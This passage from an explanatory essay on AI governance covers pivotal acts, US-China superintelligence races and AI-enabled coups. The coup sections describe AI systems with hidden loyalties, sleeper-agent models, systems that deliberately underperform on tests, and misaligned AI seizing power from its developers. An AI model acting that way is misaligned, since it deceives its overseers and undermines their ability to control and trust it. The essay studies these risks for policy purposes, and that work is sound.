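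For example, he imagines an "immune system" for AI. The whole internet would be much more secure, and a network of devices could emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices while several states install them on their own territory. Because the change would happen piece by piece, people could correct mistakes, and nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory was about to transform the world.

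Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether the plan included killing their leaders with drones. He wrote that he had chosen to say "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening any of this is, and a proposal can sound less frightening simply because it is vague.

Other readers found practical problems. Software that detects rogue AI would have to be complex and take in a lot of outside information, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. One reader also doubted that anything but a warhead could produce a strong enough pulse. If only a warhead would work, a false alarm about a computer in China would mean firing a missile at China.

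Critch said his example needed much more detail, and that he wasn't predicting humanity would manage the coordination. But the weakest part of his case is that he gives good reasons to prefer that many institutions act together and very little reason to think they will. If they don't, a careful company that follows his advice will have a safe AGI and no way to stop the next one.

The other side is weakest on what would happen after a group destroyed the world's GPUs. As one reader pointed out, every government would regard the group as an enemy. The group would have to defend itself against their armies, stop them from rebuilding the chip factories, and probably govern or control them for as long as the danger lasted. An AI that could do all that safely would hardly be limited, and it may not be much easier to build than an AI that people could trust with everything.

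### Whether a few people may decide

In an October 2022 essay, Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, addressed whether a small group should get so much control over the future. He would prefer that a competent worldwide collaboration manage the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he argued, the duty to prevent a catastrophe falls on whoever is in a position to do so.

Soares agreed that this group must not choose humanity's future. He thought it would be a tragedy if we fixed our morals in place for all time, just as it would have been if the Romans had done so. He wanted the group to end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to a process that leaves room for moral progress. He was fairly optimistic that it would, because anyone able to solve alignment would have shown unusual competence and good sense, and the serious researchers he knew were already trying to avoid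 imposing their own values.

That describes his colleagues in 2022, and the group that gets there may be quite different. Technical skill is also poor evidence that people will give up power. The handover can't be complete, because somebody has to keep preventing new AI projects while humanity deliberates. Whoever does that holds the most important power in the world, regardless of their intentions.

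### How much time it would buy

Destroying every GPU once would delay other projects only until new GPUs were made. For a longer delay, the group would have to destroy the factories too, or leave something behind that kept attacking new chips. One reader suggested long-lived machines that only attack chips, but another expected people to design chips the machines wouldn't recognize.

The value of the extra time depends on how quickly the group can work. Arbital gives the example of an AI that copies fifty researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each month of delay would then give each researcher over 800 years to work on alignment, instead of one month. But AI would probably overtake human minds before anyone could copy them, so this may not be a way to avoid building dangerous AI.

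The group might also be in a hurry. After shutting down every other project, it would have the only AI that could cure diseases or win wars, and its government and staff would probably press it to build the next one.

Governments might gain more time without anyone having a decisive lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project proposed in July to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. That would allow about fourteen years, but the proposal depends on cooperation that defenders of pivotal acts don't expect.

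### If many systems arrive together

All of this assumes that one project gets far enough ahead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If going from human ability to superintelligence takes one month, the leader finishes before the rival begins. If it takes six months, the rival is halfway through when the leader finishes. If it takes five years, a three-month lead is only 5% of the way, and a rival that close could detect an attack, resist it and perhaps retaliate.

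Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage was still possible without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, because a leader could keep its discoveries secret and pull further ahead of its rivals. But in 2026 the leading companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If progress is gradual, it's hard to see which of them could stop all the others.

A gradual build-up would also make a single careless project less dangerous. A reader of Critch's post asked why the safe AIs couldn't protect people by developing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping to settle conflicts. If the defenders have systems about as good as the attacker's, one bad system might do great harm without killing everyone.

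However, destroying the world may be much easier than controlling it. An AI that released a deadly enough virus wouldn't need to defeat anyone's army, or even to survive. One careless project could then be fatal even if no project was far enough ahead to stop the rest. The argument for controlled development is weakest in this case, because the danger would be as great as its proponents say but a lead wouldn't help.

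### From a single act to a general halt

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects that the concept encourages people to look for heroic deeds, when people mostly make complex systems safer in other ways. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky himself instead called for a worldwide and indefinite end to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He and Soares argued for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

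They also express some regret about MIRI's part in the race. The institute wanted to make AI safe, but it helped to bring about two of the projects it came to fear. It introduced two of DeepMind's founders to their first major funder, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

A halt has the same purpose as a pivotal act but doesn't require anyone to build a dangerous AI first, so it avoids the dilemma about weak and strong systems. But it requires the political agreement that Yudkowsky had mocked Critch for imagining. He hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, since someone who thinks that nobody can align a powerful AI in time may prefer an unlikely treaty to an act that would almost certainly kill everyone. A halt would still involve the threat of force, though from states and their armies. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing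 to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

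## National races to reach superintelligence first

A government that wants to stop other AI projects has means that a private group would lack, including an army, spies and some control over who can buy advanced chips. But it also faces other governments, some with nuclear weapons. The debate is mostly about the United States and China.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). Superintelligence might find an enemy's missile submarines or build a defense that no missile could get through, so that the enemy could no longer threaten to retaliate. Aschenbrenner also feared that it could make a dictatorship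 permanent.

He thought a lead would make AI safer too, because a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to work on alignment. With a year's lead, for example, it could pause for six months at the most dangerous moment and still be ahead, which it couldn't do with a month's lead. According to Rendall and colleagues, he expected the United States to use this position to negotiate an international safety regime and oversee it.

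Amodei proposed something similar that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would get ahead in AI, keep the best chips from its adversaries and achieve "robust military superiority". It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no serious rival.

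A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Katzke and Futerman wrote that December that such ideas had so far had little influence on American policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence.

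By 2026, President Trump was describing AI as a race, and Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote Mark Zuckerberg's call for steps that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In a policy paper on the situation in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead and that their large advantage in computing power makes this possible. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up.

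Limits on chip sales are different from a race, though the same people often want both. If the limits slow China down, the United States has room to slow down too. In his September essay, Amodei hopes that American companies can take more time over safety without giving up the country's lead. But China may see the limits as preparation for the military superiority he wrote about in 2024, which would give it more reason to hurry.

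### How the case for racing turns against itself

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's premises that superintelligence would let its first owner defeat every rival, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They then ask what a race would be like.

China's leaders would expect an American superintelligence to leave them at America's mercy. They would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded, while their nuclear weapons could still deter the United States. They could try hacking, or conventional strikes on data centers and chip factories, and bet that the United States wouldn't start a full nuclear war over a limited attack. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who fell behind in an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

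They see only three ways for the United States to race without a significant risk of war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but China would probably notice the data centers and their electricity use. Or China might think it could win, but then the two countries would be nearly level, and the United States would have no lead time to use for safety work.

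Better security doesn't solve this. It can stop China from keeping up by stealing the model, but China then has more reason to use force, and a project that has moved everything to a few guarded sites is easier to destroy.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race could lead to war by accident. A country falling behind might let AI decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, much as the Soviet Union automated part of that decision with its "dead hand" system. Each side might also misjudge the other's AI and expect to win. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would make control of the island matter more in a dispute that could already start a war.

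A race also makes loss of control more dangerous. An AI system that can defeat every army in the world can also defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably be harder to control than other systems too, because a decisive advantage most likely requires a sudden jump in ability, which leaves very little time to check whether the old methods of control still work.

Finally, the people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over China. Katzke and Futerman think that American democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people. Because these people would have built the system quickly and in secret, voters would have had no chance to object. Aschenbrenner feared a permanent dictatorship, but Rendall and colleagues argue that the American monopoly he wanted could also help a dictator at home.

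This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, because his argument depends on the advantage being decisive, and each of the dangers grows with that advantage. The reply does not apply to someone who expects AI to bring only steady gains in wealth and weapons. But that person also has less reason to race, since a country that comes second could still defend itself.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government could understand all this and race anyway. For example, it might believe that its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control and killing everyone, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China builds one, which will either escape or put the country at China's mercy. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build the system. Arthur Compton thought extinction was worse. He had warned of a German bomb in 1942, but when he discussed the possibility that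 the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

Most governments probably wouldn't go as far as Compton. But the 20% isn't fixed, because China's decision depends partly on what it expects the United States to do.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that each country can either hold back or race, and that the American government gives the four possible outcomes these scores (all invented):

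| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The US holds back** | 4 | 1 |
| **The US races** | 3 | 2 |

China's scores are the same with the roles reversed. Both countries do best if neither races. If China races, the United States does better to race as well, because being at China's mercy is worse than an arms race. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which neither side wants a race but each will start one if it expects the other to.

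Let p be the chance that China holds back. The expected score for holding back is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. The expected score for racing is 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better when p is more than one half.

If the score for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the expected score for racing becomes 2 + 3p, always one point more than the score for holding back. Even proof that China was holding back wouldn't change the American decision. China reasons in the same way, so both countries race and score 2, when they could have scored 4 by both holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the two countries will hold back only if something changes the scores, such as a punishment for racing.

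So it matters a great deal whether a government would rather race alone than have nobody race. Katzke and Futerman think it should prefer that nobody race, because the winner would have to avoid a war, keep control of its system and preserve its democracy. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 to the United States if all three go well and 0 otherwise. If each independently has an 85% chance of going well, all three do so 61% of the time. Racing alone is then worth about 3.7, less than the 4 for mutual restraint. If each chance is 90%, racing alone is worth about 4.4, and the government is in a prisoner's dilemma.

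Two governments could therefore agree about almost everything and still be playing different games. If only one is that optimistic, it will race, and the other will then do better to race as well. The decision depends on the beliefs of the people in power, who may be more optimistic than most researchers. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has announced its aim of "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

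### Whether China is racing

In a trust dilemma, much depends on what the other side is doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it were, at least in public, and they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have more information than the public and an interest in favorable policies.

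They also think the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a race, because it loosened its limits on chip exports several times and let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Later, on 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese customers rent. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s anyway, because China was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind.

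A secret Chinese project wouldn't show up in public statements. Chinese companies also release models only months behind the best American ones, so China could start to race from a good position. But strong companies aren't evidence of a national crash program, just as Germany's good physicists weren't evidence of a German bomb. Rendall and colleagues emphasize the danger that American talk of a race will convince China that it has to join one. A race can have at most one winner, and they see no guarantee that it would be the United States, even if the United States started it.

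### If restraint is hard to check

Even if China isn't racing now, a government that agrees to hold back needs some way to know that China is doing the same. Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections don't have to be perfect. Suppose the United States thinks there is only a 40% chance that China is holding back, so with the scores in the table it would race. Inspectors then visit China. They would find a secret project 75% of the time if there was one, and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that China is holding back rises to

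0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25) ≈ 73%.

That is well over one half, so the United States holds back, even though the inspectors would miss one secret project in four.

The result depends on how bad it would be for the United States to hold back while China raced. If that outcome scored −2 instead of 1, the United States would need to be 80% sure that China would hold back too, and these inspections wouldn't be good enough. This is why people who fear a permanent dictatorship often don't want to rely on a treaty. They may agree that a race is terrible and still think that no inspections would be good enough.

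Countries also have a reason to refuse good inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that they learn how to attack it. Military AI is hard to tell apart from civilian AI, so Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all AI to work. They are more hopeful about one covering only superintelligence, because building it would take the largest data centers, which satellites can see.

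The claim that countries could verify a treaty against building superintelligence was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now. American companies train their most capable models in huge data centers and then sell the models to the public. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether its computers are training the next commercial product or something much more dangerous. Even the company may not know until it has tested the model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would also become harder if companies could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A treaty might still delay superintelligence for years before then.

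### If an authoritarian state gets ahead

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues, as Amodei's critics on the right often do, that slowing down would help China. This is a strong argument against holding back alone. In the table, the United States scores 1 if it holds back while China races, and nobody who takes the trust dilemma seriously recommends that. But the argument doesn't show that the United States would be worse off if both countries held back.

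Bauschard (2026) criticizes the race in *The Race to What?* but agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that a slightly better model doesn't obviously bring military domination, since factories, energy, engineers and allies also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI so powerful that none of those mattered.

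The fear of China should still be taken seriously. Its government already watches its citizens closely and could use advanced AI to watch everyone, which might make it much harder to overthrow than earlier dictatorships. But if the danger is that great, the United States would benefit considerably from an agreement that stops China from building superintelligence, even if the United States had to agree not to build it either.

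A coalition of democracies can't produce such an agreement by itself. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends that the United Nations General Assembly start work on how to verify limits on frontier AI before the next major leap in capability, drawing on decades of arms control. It also calls for a body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The superpowers would have to give that body access, and the Baruch Plan failed because of disputes over inspections and the veto.

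### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to prevent a race in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expected that if a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Spies might corrupt a training run. If that failed, the rivals might attack the data center's power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data center. Because every state knows this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

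Katzke and Futerman treat such attacks as a reason not to race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack can keep the peace without much trust. Rendall and colleagues quote their warning that officials might otherwise accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than red.

The threat of sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 5. If successful sabotage reduces this to 1, and sabotage succeeds 40% of the time, racing alone is worth only 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on average. That is less than the 4 for mutual restraint, so the two countries are back in a trust dilemma. Any chance of success above 25% would have the same effect.

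A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is harder to make credible than a threat of nuclear retaliation, which a country can wait to carry out until it has been attacked. Sabotage has to come first, against something that looks like an ordinary business, and before the country can be sure what the system will do. If an intelligence explosion takes only weeks, the country may notice it too late to act.

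Rendall and colleagues give more reasons to doubt that states would stop a rival's AI program by attacking it. It is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a program. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that seems harmless. The researchers think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI was plainly improving very fast, and they cite the United States' willingness to risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

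These doubts also weaken Katzke and Futerman's warning. If governments are too skeptical or too cautious to attack a data center, a race is less likely to cause a war, but the threat of sabotage also won't stop a country from racing. If they are willing to attack, the threat might deter both countries from racing for years, but a single false alarm could start a war.

Nobody ordered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which makes a false alarm easier to imagine. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way. He wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway.

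### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The two governments have started to discuss such problems. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told him that the talks could also give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses, which is a good reason for Washington to talk but also a reason for Beijing to be careful about what it reveals. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI again during trade consultations in September, and that the Chinese side described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

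Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that they also agreed on a regular dialogue about AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and which was to meet by November. The channel could help prevent a war that neither side wants. But the investor Stephen Wu pointed out to the news agency AFP, in comments carried by The Straits Times, that its value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

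The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. If both countries keep to it, this agreement addresses Rendall and colleagues' worry about automated launch decisions. However, no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said they would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

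None of these agreements limits what either country may build. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had said, according to The Straits Times, that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thought Trump was willing to talk partly because Trump was confident that the United States was ahead. If Chan is right, a lead can make a government more willing to negotiate, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but the government may also see less reason to give anything up.

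Some people in the industry want the talks to go further. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use the dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). For such a limit to hold in both countries, the United States and China would have to agree on how to measure it and let somebody check compliance.

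Trump and Xi planned to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

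## How control of advanced AI can become power over a society

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Human involvement also matters inside a country, because a person who has to carry out an order can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners put President Mikhail Gorbachev under house arrest and sent tanks into Moscow. The officers they were counting on to storm the building where their opponents had gathered refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

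### The people who can say no

Every ruler depends on people like those officers. Soldiers have to fight, officials have to apply the laws, and workers have to produce what the government taxes. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that this dependence restrains even dictatorships, because there are often limits to how inhumane people will be. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

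A plot also becomes riskier with each person who has to know about it. If each plotter has a 2% chance (an invented number) of telling the authorities, a plot among five people stays secret about 90% of the time, but a plot among 100 people only about 13% of the time. If AI systems replace 95 of those 100 people, the chance of staying secret rises back to about 90%, unless the systems report the plot.

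Ordinary citizens can also resist a government, by going on strike or refusing to pay taxes. If AI did most of the work, a strike would achieve little, and a government that got its money from a few AI companies would need its citizens much less. Governments that rely on oil revenue already often answer less to the public than governments that depend on taxpayers.

### What a coup with AI would involve

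In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how far AI could replace a coup plotter's human supporters. In an AI-enabled coup, AI makes it possible for a small group, or even one person, to seize power illegitimately. The researchers think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI companies are most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

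The concern is about AI systems far more capable than those of 2025, which would surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning and hacking. If such systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, a company could probably afford millions or even billions of copies by 2030.

Alignment alone wouldn't prevent such a coup, since an aligned system would serve a bad owner too. If the system were misaligned and its developers hadn't noticed, it might help them seize power and later take it from them.

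### Systems that obey one person

A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put the leader's orders above everything else. The systems would have to be good enough to do those jobs, institutions would have to adopt them, and developers would have to train them to put the leader first. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since many people would watch closely whom a robot army obeys.

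Control of advanced AI could become power over a society without anyone proposing a dictatorship. In one of the study's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry because war seems close. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, asks that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out an illegal order.

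To guard against a coup, legislators could require military systems to refuse illegal orders and prevent any one person from commanding enough of them to carry one out. They could also require several officials to approve large operations and allow a court to veto them. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens.

Rules requiring military robots to refuse illegal orders are hard to write well. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what is legal, and a robot would have to decide whom to believe. Today's military systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law. Generals may not want machines that question their orders.

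These rules can also conflict with the aim of keeping AI under control. People who fear losing control of a system want it to obey its operators, while people who fear a coup want it to refuse some of their orders. A developer could try to satisfy both by training the system to refuse to help with a coup but never to resist being switched off. But a would-be dictator could switch off the system that refused and train one that would help, so other people need a say in decisions to shut down or train systems.

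### Hidden loyalties

A company could also sell a government AI systems that seem to serve the public but secretly serve someone else. Forethought thinks that the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this. It would work only if the systems hid their loyalty during testing, the company's staff didn't notice it, and a powerful institution such as the army bought them.

This would have been very difficult in 2025. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Training a prominent model this way would also have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed.

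If AI systems that obey the chief executive do that work, there may be no colleagues left to notice any tampering. Systems with a hidden loyalty could also build it into each new generation of systems. An inspection when the army buys its system might then come too late, because the tampering would have happened several generations earlier.

*AI Integrity* (2026), a study of defenses against such tampering, ranks sophisticated secret loyalties among the hardest attacks to carry out. It rates insider threats as moderately likely and suggests that executives may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to tamper with their systems during a sudden jump in AI abilities.

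The best defense is probably to let independent auditors see how a company trained its model. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. A company can also divide the work among separate teams and have several people review all the code. It can record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so others can check whether anyone has changed it.

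These measures have to work even against the chief executive, who can often overrule the people in charge of security. If the company is far ahead of everyone else, outside auditors may also lack the tools to find what it has hidden.

### Abilities that only a few people have

Even if armies and governments don't adopt AI widely, a few people could gain abilities that nobody else can match. Forethought expects fewer companies to remain at the frontier because training costs keep rising, the first company to automate its research may leave the others behind, and a government might merge all the projects into one.

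Fewer people inside each company may also have full access. Many employees can now use new models with few safeguards. Companies will restrict this access as models become more dangerous, and they will have less reason to give it to human researchers once AI does the research. But a chief executive may demand an exception, and a head of state may demand one on grounds of national security.

Outsiders may not know what the people who control advanced AI can do with it. Companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and according to Forethought, nothing required them in April 2025 to tell the public what those models could do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of this internal use, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without oversight, they could eventually start using it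 to gain power for themselves.

To prevent this, other people need access too. Forethought recommends sharing the most powerful abilities with auditors, many of the company's employees, and both the executive and legislative branches of government, and keeping records of who uses the systems and for what. It makes an exception for military abilities, which it says few people should have and several government bodies should oversee. It is hard to decide how widely to share an ability that terrorists could also use.

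These dangers also reinforce one another. An executive with an openly obedient AI workforce can order it to build hidden loyalties into later systems. Those systems could deliberately do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate them, and they could give the executive's opponents bad advice.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes several ways in which people could use such systems to take over a country:

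| Route | Who could take it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering autonomous weapons to act | A head of state or senior officers | Weapons that put one person's orders first |
| Using hidden loyalties in military systems | Most likely the head of an AI company | An army that can't properly check what it buys |
| Taking over military systems by hacking | A small group far ahead of everyone else in hacking | Autonomous weapons that share the same weaknesses |
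| Building a private force in secret | The head of an AI company, a head of state or a senior officer | AI and robots that can design and make weapons without human workers |
| A conventional coup, or removing checks on power one by one | Senior officers or a head of state | Much better AI for strategy and propaganda than opponents have |

The first three routes need an army that already uses autonomous weapons, but it doesn't have to use them for everything. In the past, a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

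The last route is the most familiar, because elected leaders have removed checks on their own power without AI. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they don't have enough staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could watch far more people and enforce minor laws selectively against opponents. Each step might be legal, and people might not be able to identify a day when a coup happened.

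A leader who is powerful enough to attempt a coup may also be powerful enough to remove the safeguards against it. Forethought replies that changing some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to a government, requires more than one party's consent. Others may survive if they don't slow the work down much, because a leader then has no good excuse for removing them. The most convincing reply is that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. A safeguard that a determined plotter could remove might still keep such people from getting one.

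### Why careful development can make a coup easier

A careful developer would create some of these conditions for good reasons. It would limit who can use a dangerous model and reveal little about it, to keep it away from criminals and spies. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have been sensible. But if the model had also been far better than any person or other model at planning and designing weapons, the same restrictions would have given a few people at one company a dangerous amount of power.

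Fear of falling behind also weakens checks. A company that thinks its rivals are three months behind has a reason to postpone a two-month audit, and an army that expects war has a reason to buy systems nobody has tested properly. Forethought accepts that a single national project could slow the race and make theft harder. But then nobody else might have AI good enough to check the project's systems, and the army and government would both depend on one supplier.

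A mission to save the world can make dissent look dangerous. Security officers wouldn't let Rotblat tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, and Critch expected a company planning a pivotal act to start seeing doubters as potential traitors. If AI systems replace the staff, there may also be no employees left to object or warn the public.

The mission can even motivate a coup. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves runs a secure American project to build superintelligence in 2030. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. On the advice of an AI system that only he can use, he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state. Throughout, he could have told himself that he was keeping a dangerous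 technology away from people who would misuse it.

A lead large enough to stop every other AI project would probably also be large enough to carry out a coup, so a group that wants such a lead can't promise not to acquire the means for a coup.

### Gaining power without a coup

AI companies could also gain a great deal of power slowly and legally, for example through wealth. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's warning that AI could create "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and give their owners outsize political influence. He and Anthropic's six other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Economic power is still fairly spread out by comparison. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%.

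AI companies also lobby the government. Anthropic spent more on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). Lobbying isn't necessarily bad, and Amodei has asked for laws that would slow his own company down. But legislators rely on the companies for much of what they know about AI, so the companies can influence both the rules and the evidence legislators use to write them.

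Governments might also come to depend on a company's AI for their most important work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes this as a way a company or its systems could gain power over a government without anyone planning it. A company that could switch off the AI a ministry relies on would have a strong position in any disagreement with the minister.

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War over limits on military use of its models a "warning shot". A company that refuses to let an army use its models for some purpose can check the government's power, much like an officer who refuses an order. But nobody elected the company, and it could use the same power for its own benefit. In 2026, the American government was still clearly the stronger side, since it could stop Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 to customers.

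Finally, AI companies can influence the people who use their products. Some companies have tens or hundreds of millions of users, and Amodei writes that they could use their products to "brainwash" these users. A slight but consistent political bias would be much harder to notice than brainwashing, and hard to distinguish from a company's ordinary choices about how its model answers questions.

Voters, courts and competitors have time to respond to all of these routes. But they may not agree on when a company has become too powerful, and its power becomes harder to limit as the company grows.

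### What the heads of the companies say

The people who run AI companies acknowledge much of this. In his January essay, Amodei ranks the actors he fears might misuse AI to gain power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies. He finds it "somewhat awkward" to include companies, since he runs one. He ranks them lower because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do to gain power would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

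He suggests that companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware in private, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products as propaganda. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also reports his worry that there is so much money and power in AI that leaders will be tempted to play down its risks. According to Fortune, he has said he is "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is already concentrated in the industry, and he thinks this happened "almost by accident".

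Altman wrote on 14 September 2026 that AI could go very badly in two ways. Humans could lose control of it, or it could concentrate too much power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He thought the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to force its worldview on everyone else. In a longer version of the post, included in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he also mentions the danger of one country or lab gaining too much power.

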